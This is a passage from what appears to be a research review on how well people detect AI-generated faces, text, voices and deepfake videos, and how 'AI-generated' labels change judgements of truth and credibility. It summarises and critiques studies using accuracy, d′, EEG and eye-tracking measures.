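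Kim and Kim recount that, with earlier face generators, people judged some AI faces, especially White ones, to be human more often than they did real human faces. Miller and colleagues called this "AI hyperrealism" in 2023. People who make this error are responding to a real difference between the faces but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, which is different from being unable to tell them apart. Their d′ is negative, and they would do better by reversing their answers.

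### Text and misplaced confidence

Readers of text can make the same mistake. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested 254 native Czech speakers in February and March 2025. They gave the model GPT-4o the first 500 words of Czech texts from many genres and had it continue each one. Participants saw 17 pairs of passages, each with about 100 words from an AI continuation beside a passage by the original author. For each pair, they said which passage was easier to read and which one they thought a person had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

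A random half of the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right. They averaged 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% for those who received no feedback until the end.

Without feedback, the surer people were, the less often they were right, and those who felt most sure were right less than half the time. With feedback, people who felt very sure were right much more often. Confidence and accuracy were now positively linked, but the link was not statistically reliable once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups (4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without), so feedback changed when people felt sure rather than how sure they felt overall.

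Many of the mistakes involved ease of reading. Participants tended to assume that a person had written the easier passage in a pair, but they found the AI passage easier in about 70% of pairs, so fluent prose made them less suspicious of AI text. Feedback weakened this assumption but did not remove it. Participants without feedback also seem to have expected AI to write in a static, formal style, which helped them only when the passages fit that expectation.

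A few people who got no feedback were wrong so consistently that they were probably relying on a cue that indicated the opposite of what they thought. Nobody who got feedback did this, presumably because a few corrections were enough to make them drop the cue. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that skilled intuition depends on quick feedback. By contrast, people who frequently used AI in everyday life did no better than others in either group.

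Jakesch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023, using older language models and texts such as job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles. As Milička and colleagues summarize it, some features of the language predicted AI authorship, but people relied on features that did not.

Confidence was also a poor guide in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), a study of fake product reviews. Participants performed near chance and were much more confident than accurate, and their confidence did not correlate significantly with their performance. Although they received no feedback, they became slightly more accurate but less confident during the task.

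A larger recent experiment found somewhat higher average accuracy. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 214 people on 500 texts, half of them AI-written, across ten genres. After low-quality responses were removed, about 59% of the remaining 7,943 judgements were correct. Participants leaned slightly towards answering "human", and practice improved their accuracy by a negligible 0.1–0.2%. When participants selected reasons for their answers, monotony and a lack of coherence were associated with answering "AI", but giving reasons had very little effect on accuracy. Two automated detectors scored 88% on the same material, so the texts contained usable differences that most readers missed.

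Loth, Kappes and Pahl used a more informative design in two analyses of news texts. Participants rated how likely a text was to come from a machine and, separately, how likely it was to be fake. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people rated human texts and texts from six models, the newest being GPT-4o, as almost equally likely to come from a machine. However, about 98% of the texts came from AI, so the comparison rests on very few human texts.

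The same analysis divided participants into "Skeptics", who gave everything low ratings, and "Believers", who gave everything high ratings. Both patterns are response bias, though the Skeptics' low ratings can look like vigilance.

In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report on 504 participants who used the same online platform. Those who said they knew more about fake news were more suspicious that texts came from a machine, but hardly more accurate. In *Can Humans Tell?*, such self-reported knowledge did predict accuracy, with a correlation of 0.35. The two analyses disagree, so neither is good evidence about whether knowledge helps.

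Response speed offers another indirect test of gut feeling. In *Interrupting the Chain*, people identified a text's origin correctly 47.8% of the time when they took 34 seconds or less, and 56.4% of the time when they took longer. If people had a quick and reliable sense of AI text, their fast answers should have been accurate. But the researchers did not control how long people took, so some of the fast answers may have been careless.

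The pattern was different for portraits. In Kim and Kim's study, phone users were about half a second faster when they correctly recognised an AI portrait than when they correctly accepted a real photograph. Some AI portraits may have contained a flaw that people noticed at once. Quick reactions may therefore be more informative for faces than for news articles, which people cannot take in at a glance.

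### People who recognise AI text well

Some people are much better at recognizing AI writing than the averages suggest. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as National Geographic, and an AI model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

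Four of the nine readers either did not use language models or did not use them for writing. On the first 60 articles, they identified 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.1. The other five frequently used language models for tasks such as editing and copywriting. They identified 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones, for a d′ above 3. Despite this difference in accuracy, the two groups reported similar confidence, at 4.03 out of 5 for the first group and 4.39 for the second.

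The five experts read 300 articles in all, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and their majority vote was wrong about one. They had no training and no feedback from the researchers. They noticed words the models overused, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The weaker readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone, and thought people wrote more grammatically than AI, when the reverse was true.

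After one frequent user did almost perfectly in an initial test, Russell and colleagues recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, all of whom also did well. Because these five experts were not chosen at random, the result shows that the skill exists but not how common it is. The experts also wrote a paragraph explaining each decision, so the result is better evidence about careful reading than about a passing feeling of unease.

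The experts' skill also depended partly on which model wrote the article. One expert identified 87% to 100% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, and none when the researchers instructed o1-pro to write in a more human way. This expert had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The other four still did well, which suggests that readers who use several cues can still recognize AI writing when one cue fails.

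Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also tested how good people can be at detecting AI text. Their 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages and nine subject areas. They found that human and AI text differed mainly in concreteness, cultural nuance and diversity. Describing these differences in the models' prompts partly closed the gap in more than half of the cases.

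Frequent use of AI went with near-perfect detection among Russell and colleagues' readers but made no difference in the Czech study, perhaps because the two studies differed in the kind of use and the texts. The Czech question covered use of any kind, whereas Russell and colleagues' experts worked with AI prose for a living or close to it. The Czech passages were also only about 100 words long, and GPT-4o wrote them as continuations of a human author's text, which left much less room for a formulaic structure or a telltale conclusion. People probably learn to recognise AI writing by reading a lot of it critically, and they still need a long enough passage to judge.

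### Voices

In Ramos's review, all three estimates of how accurately people detect AI voices are reliably above chance. In one of the studies, 36 Korean listeners identified 75.4% of voices correctly. But the largest study, with 294 listeners, concluded that people are "poorly equipped" to detect AI voice clones. Both can be true because people can do better than chance and still make too many mistakes to rely on their hearing when a caller asks for money.

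Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested whether people could tell AI voices from human ones in fraudulent phone calls. They played 16 short clips to 22 people in the United States. Two men recorded half of the clips, and two voices from the commercial speech service Play.ht supplied the rest. All four voices used the same scripts, with every "uh" and "um" written in. Listeners correctly classified only 37.5% of the clips as human or AI.

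Listeners could also answer "uncertain", which Bhatti and colleagues counted as wrong, so the figure does not show that listeners did worse than guessing. Someone who chose "uncertain" for a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would score 37.5% on average. The d′ of about zero is more informative.

Listeners' confidence did not match their accuracy either. For several clips that most listeners got wrong, around half of the listeners said they were "very confident". They took hesitation, breathing and emotion as signs of a person, and a smooth or monotonous voice as a sign of AI. These cues sound sensible, but the scripts gave the AI voices the same hesitations as the human ones, and some of the human recordings were monotonous.

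The review's more favourable results may still hold for other voices. The experiment used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so one unusually natural AI voice or awkward human reader could change the outcome. Ordinary people reading a scripted "um" may well sound artificial, and the most common verdict on five of the eight human clips was "AI".

*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) offers better evidence about the sense that something is wrong. In December 2025, 47 listeners heard 20 clips. Five were real, five were wholly synthetic, and ten were real speech with synthetic segments spliced in. The synthetic speech came from five open-source models and the commercial service ElevenLabs. Listeners marked any part that sounded fake, then rated the voice on qualities such as how mechanical, expressive and clear it sounded.

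Listeners marked only 8.3% of the wholly synthetic speech as synthetic, little more than the 3.6% of real speech that they marked by mistake. But their ratings of the voices clearly separated real, spliced and wholly synthetic clips. On a five-point scale for overall quality, wholly synthetic voices scored 1.15 points lower than real ones, with spliced clips in between. Erscoi and Kinnunen conclude that listeners picked up a difference that did not carry over into their explicit decisions. If so, a person could feel that a caller sounds slightly wrong and still do what the caller asks.

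The gap between rating and marking may be smaller than it looks. Listeners could mark a suspicious moment with a single flag, which covered only a fraction of a second. Someone who thought a whole clip was fake but placed one flag in it would seem to have missed nearly everything. When the researchers combined the listeners' marks into a verdict on each clip, all five wholly synthetic clips were classed as partly synthetic, and four of the five real clips as real. As a group, the listeners noticed that the synthetic clips contained something fake but greatly underestimated how much. The ratings might also reflect ordinary differences in sound quality, and listeners gave them while searching for fakes.

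### Sensing origin and sensing error

Being able to tell perfectly whether AI wrote something would not have helped the man who asked a chatbot about ski insurance. He already knew that an AI system had written the reply, but he needed to know whether the policy covered him away from the marked runs.

Most of these experiments could not have tested for error, because the researchers deliberately ignored or removed it. Milička and colleagues told GPT-4o that its continuations of the Czech texts did not need to be factually correct. Loth and colleagues checked the AI texts in *Can Humans Tell?* for factual consistency, so that participants would respond to style rather than mistakes. Russell and colleagues' experts looked for words like "crucial" and for hopeful endings, which can appear as easily in an accurate article as in a false one.

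*Interrupting the Chain*, by Loth and colleagues, is more useful here because it reports how people judged true and false AI texts on both questions. The last column shows the d′ of each kind of judgement as an alarm for false content, calculated from the pooled percentages.

| Judgement about an AI text | False texts | True texts | d′ for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A machine wrote this" | 58.6% | 44.6% | 0.35 |
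| "This is fake" | 75.1% | 34.2% | 1.08 |

People suspected more often that a machine had written an AI text when the text was false. But that suspicion was a weak sign of falsehood, and asking people directly whether the text was fake worked about three times as well by this measure. The texts came from models no newer than GPT-4o, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

The weak link may arise because noticing an error leads readers to suspect AI. Participants judged both the origin and the accuracy of the same text, and many of them may associate AI with fake news. A reader who noticed an implausible claim could have inferred that a machine wrote it. In that case, her sense that the text came from AI did not help her find the error.

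## Uncanniness, brain recordings and eye movements

Most research on unease, as opposed to detection, uses faces and usually starts from an idea that the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori published in 1970.

### The uncanny valley and its explanations

Mori proposed that people feel more affinity for a robot or puppet as it becomes more humanlike, until it looks almost human but something is still off. Affinity then drops sharply, and recovers only as the likeness becomes complete. This dip is called the uncanny valley. In *Realness of face images can be decoded from non-linear modulation of EEG*, Chen, Stephani and colleagues (2024) list several explanations for it and judge most inconclusive, because they cannot account for every uncanny object. The explanations differ on what causes the feeling, so they also differ on what it could warn people of.

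Perhaps people dislike being unable to tell whether a face is human. Eeriness would then reflect doubt about a face's origin, so it would be strongest for borderline faces, including those of real people who look odd, and absent for an AI face that easily passes for a photograph.

Alternatively, a face may seem eerie because its features don't match, as when lifelike skin surrounds glassy eyes. *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* (Fitzpatrick, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 paper by MacDorman and Chattopadhyay that favours this account. In the 2016 paper, inconsistent realism increased the uncanny valley effect, while making the category harder to judge did not. If mismatch is the cause, eeriness is evidence of a flaw in the image, and it will track AI origin for as long as AI-generated images have such flaws and photographs don't.

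Other researchers attribute the feeling to an evolved avoidance of disease, or to lifeless-looking faces reminding people of death. If the feeling evolved to protect against infection, it is a false alarm whenever a picture triggers it, because people can't catch a disease from a picture.

None of these accounts connects eeriness to whether a statement is true. If the insurance company gives its chatbot an animated face whose lips move out of time with the words, the customer may recoil from a correct answer about skiing away from the marked runs. He may also feel comfortable with a wrong answer if the animation is flawless.

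### Ratings of synthetic faces

People report something like the uncanny valley for some objects. Fitzpatrick and colleagues had 20 people rate photographs for uncanniness on a seven-point scale. Realistic silicone masks averaged 4.5, obvious Halloween masks 4.3 and real faces 2.7. In a separate experiment, people rated androids, which are robots built to look human, more negatively than mechanical robots or humans on scales such as liking and friendliness.

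AI-generated faces may no longer fall into the uncanny valley. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, note that early synthetic faces often did, but that newer techniques can avoid it. In 2022, Nightingale and Farid had 223 people rate 128 faces for trustworthiness, and the AI faces scored 7.7% higher than the real ones. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) describe that result in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* and report that their own 54 participants rated AI faces as more attractive than real ones, at 4.58 against 3.55 out of 7. Neither study had participants rate eeriness, but eerie faces should have scored badly on both scales.

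AI faces may even feel familiar. Sulimani and colleagues later showed their participants pairs of faces and asked which one they had seen before. When a pair mixed an AI face with a real one, participants were right 79.8% of the time if they had seen the AI face before, but only 58.2% of the time if they had seen the real one. So they chose the AI face in about 61% of these pairs, although it was the right answer in only half.

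Sulimani and colleagues suggest that people may recognise AI faces better than real ones. A bias towards choosing AI faces is a simpler explanation of the results, because people did better when both faces in a pair were real (74.8%) than when both were AI faces (65.5%).

Fraudsters use AI portraits on social media accounts. If such faces look slightly more trustworthy than real ones, as these ratings suggest, people who rely on unease to spot fake profiles will tend to be more suspicious of the real ones.

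### Visible glitches in AI video

Visible flaws do affect how eerie people find AI content. In *Psychological mechanisms linking AI hallucinations to user trust and behavioral intentions*, Liu, Sun and Xiao (2026) made three five-second AI videos of the same scene with increasing visual distortion, and had 408 people rate all three on seven-point scales.

| Distortion | Anomalies noticed | Eeriness | Realism | Trust |
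|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.45 | 5.42 | 3.64 | 3.33 |
| Medium | 6.32 | 5.93 | 2.23 | 2.01 |
| High | 6.59 | 6.11 | 2.11 | 1.92 |

As distortion increased from low to medium, trust fell by 1.32 points while eeriness rose by only 0.51. Eeriness was already high for the cleanest clip. Liu and colleagues did not include any real footage, so it is unclear how eerie these viewers would have rated an ordinary video. About 94% of them had a background in design, visual media or film, so they may notice flaws that other people miss.

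In a separate analysis, Liu and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over the three clips and examined what predicted trust. Perceived realism predicted it very strongly (standardised coefficient 0.86), while eeriness hardly predicted it at all (−0.08). Part of that gap is probably due to overlap between the trust and realism questions. One trust item was whether the characters looked "natural and trustworthy", and one realism item was whether the movements looked "natural and credible". Participants may have given the same opinion on both, as with the three sliders in the skin lesion study.

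Liu and colleagues call the distortions "AI hallucinations", a term that more often refers to false statements. But a visible glitch is only one kind of error. Viewers have watched faces and bodies move all their lives, which gives them the long practice that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. That practice doesn't help them detect a fabricated video of a politician taking a bribe if the video has no glitches. A visible glitch also doesn't mean that what a video says is false, since a presenter with six fingers may give the correct date of an election.

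### Differences between observers

The same face can feel uncanny to one person and ordinary to another. *Uncanny or Not?* (Waters, 2025) analysed 57 comments by Reddit users who identified themselves as autistic. Some said they had never had the feeling, while one wrote, "I sometimes find real people uncanny". Waters chose the 57 from 180 eligible comments for their detail, so they show that these experiences exist but not how common they are.

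Waters also cites an experiment by Feng and colleagues that compared 26 autistic children with 26 typically developing children, all aged five to eight. The children chose between morphed faces of varying realism, and only the typically developing group showed an uncanny valley. For someone who finds real faces uncanny, the feeling is a poor sign that content came from AI, and an even poorer sign that it contains errors.

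### Brain and gaze responses to deepfake videos

People might also react to a fake without being aware of it. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage changes at the scalp, and an eye tracker records where people look, so neither relies on what people report. If these recordings could distinguish real content from fakes that people mistake for real, then viewers' reactions would contain a useful signal that training or equipment might make usable.

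Arisoy, Huq and colleagues tested this with deepfakes in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (September 2026). The deepfakes were videos in which software had put one person's face on another's body. Participants watched 104 silent clips of about 13 seconds each. Half were genuine videos of a named person. Most of the rest were deepfakes, and a few were unaltered videos of people who look like Tom Cruise, Barack Obama or Donald Trump. After each clip, participants said whether it showed the named person. Nobody told them that the study was about deepfakes.

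Arisoy and colleagues had usable EEG recordings from 20 people and gaze recordings from 24. Software used the EEG to estimate how engaged each viewer was, second by second. Neither these estimates nor the gaze measures differed reliably between real and deepfake videos. Estimated engagement was lower for the look-alike videos than for the other categories.

Arisoy and colleagues conclude that deepfakes evade both conscious and subconscious defences, but their own data contradict the claim about conscious defences. Leaving out the look-alike category, participants rejected 70.4% of the deepfakes and only 13.3% of the genuine clips, for a d′ of about 1.65. Since participants answered differently to real and fake clips, something in their brains must have differed too, but the measures were too coarse to detect it. Arisoy and colleagues acknowledge that their one-second measures cannot detect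 a brief response, such as the one that Gupta and colleagues found in 2020 at about 1.3 seconds.

They also argue that the equipment must have worked, because it distinguished the look-alike videos. That shows only that it could detect some differences. The categories differed in who appeared and how well viewers knew them, and those differences may affect engagement far more than whether a face is real or a good copy.

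Participants fixated longer on clips they rejected than on clips they accepted, for both deepfakes and genuine videos. Longer fixation therefore went with distrust whether or not the distrust was correct.

Familiarity also made participants less suspicious. They accepted 31.9% of deepfakes of celebrities they knew, compared with 20.4% of deepfakes of actors they had only just been introduced to, and they rejected 9.6% of the celebrities' genuine clips, compared with 28.2% of the actors'. Although they accepted more deepfakes of the celebrities, they were better overall at telling the celebrities' deepfakes from their genuine clips (d′ of 1.77, against 1.40 for the actors).

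### Faces chosen for looking artificial

An October 2026 study used finer measures. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, first had 169 people rate 320 faces made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, on a scale from 0 (definitely human) to 100 (definitely AI). They kept the 82 faces that raters agreed looked AI-made, which averaged 78, and discarded the other 238 as ambiguous or human-looking. Thirty other people then viewed 120 AI faces and 120 photographs of real people while the researchers recorded EEG and gaze. (Since only 82 faces had passed the selection, at least 38 of the 120 cannot have come from it.)

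Mitrevska and colleagues examined event-related potentials, which are brain responses averaged over many presentations and timed from the moment a picture appears:

- The N2, at 200 to 350 milliseconds, is associated with noticing something unexpected.
- The P3, at 300 to 500 milliseconds, is associated with re-evaluating what one sees.
- The late positive potential, at 400 to 800 milliseconds, is associated with emotional significance.

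None of the brain responses differed reliably between AI faces and photographs. The estimated differences were 0.04 microvolts or less, and the 95% intervals extended no further than 0.12 microvolts from zero. Eye fixations were about 2% shorter on AI faces.

Mitrevska and colleagues infer that viewers may have no perceptual signal that a realistic face is AI-generated. That is hard to accept, because they had picked AI faces that people could recognise as AI-generated. The pictures also differed in style. The photographs had white backgrounds and grey clothing, while the AI images tended to have pastel backgrounds and smoothed skin. Viewers could probably see these differences, yet their average brain responses to the two sets were about the same, so similar averages are poor evidence that people cannot tell two kinds of face apart. Participants also rated how AI-made each face looked, which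 could have settled whether they could tell, but the paper reports no results from those ratings.

The selection is also a problem for anyone looking for a hidden signal, because such a signal would be most valuable for faces that fool people, and the researchers discarded those faces.

### Why a classifier can find what a person does not feel

Averages can hide differences that a classifier (a program trained on labelled examples) can find. If artificial faces raise the voltage at one electrode by one unit and lower it at another by one unit, the average of the two stays the same, but the gap between them changes by two units. A classifier that receives both voltages can learn to use that gap.

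Fitzpatrick and colleagues found this kind of pattern in two experiments, with 29 and 30 people. Averaged brain responses to real faces did not differ convincingly from responses to androids or silicone masks. A classifier nevertheless reached 62% accuracy for androids and 76% for masks, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy peaked twice, first at 100 to 200 milliseconds and again at around 600 milliseconds. They attribute the early peak to simple differences between the images, such as edges and colours, and suggest that the later one may correspond to the sense of unease.

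If the late signal reflects unease, it should be stronger for pictures that people rate as more uncanny, but Fitzpatrick and colleagues leave this comparison to future work. Participants were also deciding whether each picture showed a real face and preparing to press a button, so the signal may reflect the decision. They recognised the androids (d′ = 2.27) and masks (d′ = 1.29) fairly well, so the signal did not reflect knowledge that was missing from their answers.

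Chen and colleagues tested more realistic faces but recorded only ten people. The pictures showed a male and a female face in six versions, from a simple cartoon to a photograph, and none came from a generative AI system. A classifier could distinguish the photographs from the most realistic artificial version with 65.8% accuracy using eight seconds of EEG, and 59.3% using two seconds. The same six pictures at each level of realism appeared in every session, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those particular pictures.

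The best case for a brain signal that people's judgments don't reflect is a 2022 study by Moshel and colleagues. As Arisoy and colleagues describe it, EEG reliably separated real faces from AI-generated ones that participants often misclassified. Results for video are weaker. A classifier that Gupta and colleagues trained on EEG from people watching real and fake videos had an AUC of 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

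Successful decoding shows that the brain's responses contain information about the picture, but not that this information makes anyone uneasy. The person might feel nothing, for several reasons. Researchers train the classifier with the right answers, whereas a viewer rarely learns which faces were fake. The classifier can also use any difference between real and fake faces. If AI faces have smoother skin, a viewer's visual system will respond to the smoothness, but the viewer may attribute it to flattering light. Finally, the classifier usually has far more data than a single glance provides. Fitzpatrick and colleagues trained theirs on averages over a fifth of the available trials, while someone scrolling past a profile picture sees it once.

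### What samples of about 30 can show

Small samples make it easy to miss real effects. Researchers often express the size of an effect as d, the average difference between two conditions divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. In a standard two-sided test where everyone sees both conditions, 30 people give an 80% chance of detecting a d of about 0.53. For the same chance, d has to be about 0.66 with 20 people and about 1 with ten. Arisoy and colleagues state that about 20 people are enough for a d of 0.5, but the standard calculation gives 34. With 20, the test would miss an effect of that size about 44% of the time.

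A large number of trials can partly make up for this. Mitrevska and colleagues showed each participant 240 faces, which is why the intervals around their estimates are narrow. Their study is good evidence that any average difference in those three brain responses was very small for those pictures. But a sample of 30 people with an average age of 26 tells us little about how much individuals vary, and recruiting more of them would not show whether the result holds for another image generator.

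### Faces labelled real or fake

Mitrevska and colleagues also labeled some faces "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", and the labels could be true or false. Labels clearly changed how people looked at the pictures. On AI faces, people made about 4% more fixations when there was a label, and their fixations were about 5% shorter. On photographs, the number of fixations hardly changed. The label was in a corner of the image, and the researchers counted fixations anywhere on the image, so some of the extra fixations may have been glances at the label.

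The brain responses to labels are less certain. The N2 tended to be larger for faces with a correct label than for faces with none, and the P3 tended to be larger for faces with a false label, but both 95% intervals include zero. If the P3 effect is real, it suggests that viewers had some cue to a face's origin, because they would need one to react to a mismatch between the label and the face.

Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023) avoided that complication in *Deepfake smiles matter less* by using only real photographs. They told 30 people that some of the faces were AI-generated, and showed the word "REAL" or "FAKE" before each one. Participants then rated how positive or negative the expression was on a scale from 1 to 101. Smiles averaged 75.0 when labelled "REAL" and 73.1 when labelled "FAKE", and participants took about 77 milliseconds longer to rate the supposedly fake ones. The label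 did not reliably change ratings of angry or neutral faces.

Eiserbeck and colleagues also report that several brain responses distinguished smiling from neutral faces only when participants believed the faces were real. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, the effect of a smile did not differ significantly between faces labelled "REAL" and faces labelled "FAKE" for any of the brain responses. In the earliest response, at around 100 milliseconds, smiling and neutral faces differed by 0.51 microvolts under the "REAL" label, which was statistically significant, and by a similar 0.40 under the "FAKE" label, which was not.

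The ratings are firmer evidence. Every photograph was real, so the label alone caused the small drop in ratings for smiles labelled fake. Angry faces kept their effect under either label, and Eiserbeck and colleagues suggest that exposing negative content as fake may therefore not remove its effect. This goes well beyond their data, since a photograph of an angry stranger is very different from a forged video that accuses somebody of a crime.

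## Experiments that change only the label

Researchers can change only the label on a piece of content to test whether the label itself affects how people respond. Without such a test, cause and effect are hard to separate. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) showed 785 people unlabelled news items, social media posts and phishing messages, some of them AI-generated. The more strongly participants suspected that a post came from AI, the less they believed it. But a leading reason they gave for attributing news to AI was that it did not seem true, so the doubt may have come before the suspicion.

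Suppose everyone reads the same text, and researchers tell a random half of the readers that AI wrote it. If that half distrusts the text more, the extra distrust cannot come from the text's quality, whether or not the label is true.

This design alone cannot show whether the extra distrust helps people tell false items from true ones. To test that, researchers have to show both true and false items with and without the label. If F is the average distrust of false items and T is the average distrust of true ones, the label improves discrimination when it increases F − T and worsens discrimination when it decreases F − T. If F and T rise equally, only response bias has changed.

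In most of these experiments, people rated accuracy or credibility, so the results show what they judged but not whether they felt any unease.

### The size of the penalty

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the most representative sample. In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by randomly sampling addresses read a short article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the page ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

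People who saw the label rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. They were also slightly less interested in learning more about the policy (0.096 points on a four-point scale). Their support for the policy and their concern about misinformation in online news were about the same as everyone else's.

A random half of the participants had first read a neutral explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. This reduced the penalty for the label by 0.160 points, which implies a fall from roughly 0.24 points to 0.08. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to increase the penalty. Part of the reaction to the label may have been surprise at an unfamiliar technology, since only 47% of those asked had heard "quite a lot" or "a great deal" about generative AI. If so, the penalty may have shrunk since 2024.

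*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) had earlier found a similar penalty in two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, Americans rated either the accuracy of 16 headlines or their own willingness to share them. Each story had one headline written by a human and one written by ChatGPT from the full article. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for the label "False", so people did not treat "AI" as equivalent to "false". The AI label lowered ratings by about as much when the researchers wrongly applied it to human-written headlines.

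Without labels, participants rated the AI versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones on a six-point scale. Labelling the AI versions lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, which removed nearly all of this advantage.

The second experiment examined what people think the label means. The label had no reliable effect when participants learned either that AI had only polished an article written by a journalist or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. When they learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the label lowered their ratings about as much as it did for people who received no explanation. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise.

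Some experiments find no penalty. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-generated messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Almost 95% of those who were given an author believed what they were told, but the label did not significantly affect how accurate they judged the message to be. The word "expert" may explain this result, because readers who see only "AI-generated" may still doubt the AI's competence.

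### Labels on true and false content

The European Union requires labels on some AI content partly to protect people from disinformation. To do this without making people worse off in other ways, labels must help them tell true content from false.

Half of the headlines in Altay and Gilardi's experiment were false, and the label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by about the same amount. Participants were fairly good at telling the two apart without labels, rating true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones, and most of that gap remained when the headlines were labelled. The label made participants more suspicious but no better at distinguishing true headlines from false ones.

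Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether labels make people think harder about truth or merely give them a shortcut. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged whether the claims in 24 illustrated social media posts were true. Half of the images were AI-generated, and half of the claims beside each kind of image were false. One group saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI image. A third group saw one in three images mislabelled, with labels missing from some AI images and added to some human-made ones.

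Participants correctly rejected false claims beside AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people who saw labels also rejected more of the true claims beside AI images and accepted more of the false claims beside human-made images. Their d′, which measures how well they told true claims from false ones, was 0.41, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels. Response bias did not differ reliably between the two groups.

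Participants distrusted labelled posts more and unlabelled posts less, but became no better at spotting false claims. The drop in d′ is tiny and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it is weak evidence that labels do harm overall, though it does count against the hope that labels prompt people to check. Participants also relied on wrong labels, and were more likely to believe a false claim when its AI image lacked a label.

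It is less clear that labels make people too trusting of unlabelled content. Altay and Gilardi found no reliable change in ratings of unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that images may affect people differently from text.

In an experiment in China between March and May 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts written in the style of the social network Weibo, four about food safety and four about preventing disease. GPT-4 had written all of them from articles on a Chinese website that debunks rumours. Half gave the facts and half repeated the rumour. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

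The published regression coefficients give the following differences in credibility relative to a labelled true post, in points on a five-point scale.

| | Without notice | With notice |
|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.21 | 0 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 |

Without the notice, participants rated true posts 0.84 points more credible than false ones. The notice lowered ratings of true posts by 0.21 points and raised ratings of false posts by 0.71. False posts were then rated slightly higher than true ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. On these figures, the notice stopped participants from telling true posts from false ones.

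The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, and as cold, which hurts true explanations. They did not test this idea, and it doesn't explain why a true post about heart health would sound less factual than a false one.

The effect also varied a lot between topics. For people with average attitudes towards AI, the notice raised the credibility of false food posts by 1.05 points, while the implied rise for false posts about disease was only about 0.4. There were just two false posts on each topic, so one unusual post could have had a large influence. The researchers found no significant differences between individual posts, but acknowledge that they had too few posts to be confident.

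The notice's effect also varied with participants' attitudes towards AI. Among people with relatively positive attitudes, it raised the credibility of false food posts by 1.42 points and lowered that of true ones by 0.19. Among people with relatively negative attitudes, it raised the credibility of false posts by only 0.69 and lowered that of true ones by 0.44. Dislike of AI was therefore associated with lower ratings for both true and false labelled posts, as the affect heuristic predicts.

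Other experiments conflict with the Chinese result. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made people less likely to believe false claims, and Altay and Gilardi found that labels reduced belief in true and false headlines alike. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, Li and Yang (2024) tested labels on accurate and inaccurate articles and found no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility. Manghi's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias* reports a laboratory experiment with rewards for performance. Instead of a simple label, participants saw an estimate of the probability that a news item came from AI. They were not significantly more accurate at sorting true news from false with the estimate than without it.

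AI labels may boost false posts in general, but the Chinese experiment would need to be repeated with many more posts to establish that. Still, none of these experiments found that labels made people better overall at telling true from false.

### Mixed sets and eerie models

How much people distrust an AI label can depend on what else they think they are seeing. In three experiments reported by Jakesch and colleagues in 2019, people judged the trustworthiness of Airbnb hosts from their profiles. They distrusted hosts whose profiles they believed AI had written, but only when they thought they were looking at a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect (replicants are the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*).

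Contrast may simply make AI authorship more noticeable. People might also infer something about the host. Using AI to write a profile doesn't distinguish one host from another if every host does it, but if only some do, those hosts may seem lazy or evasive.

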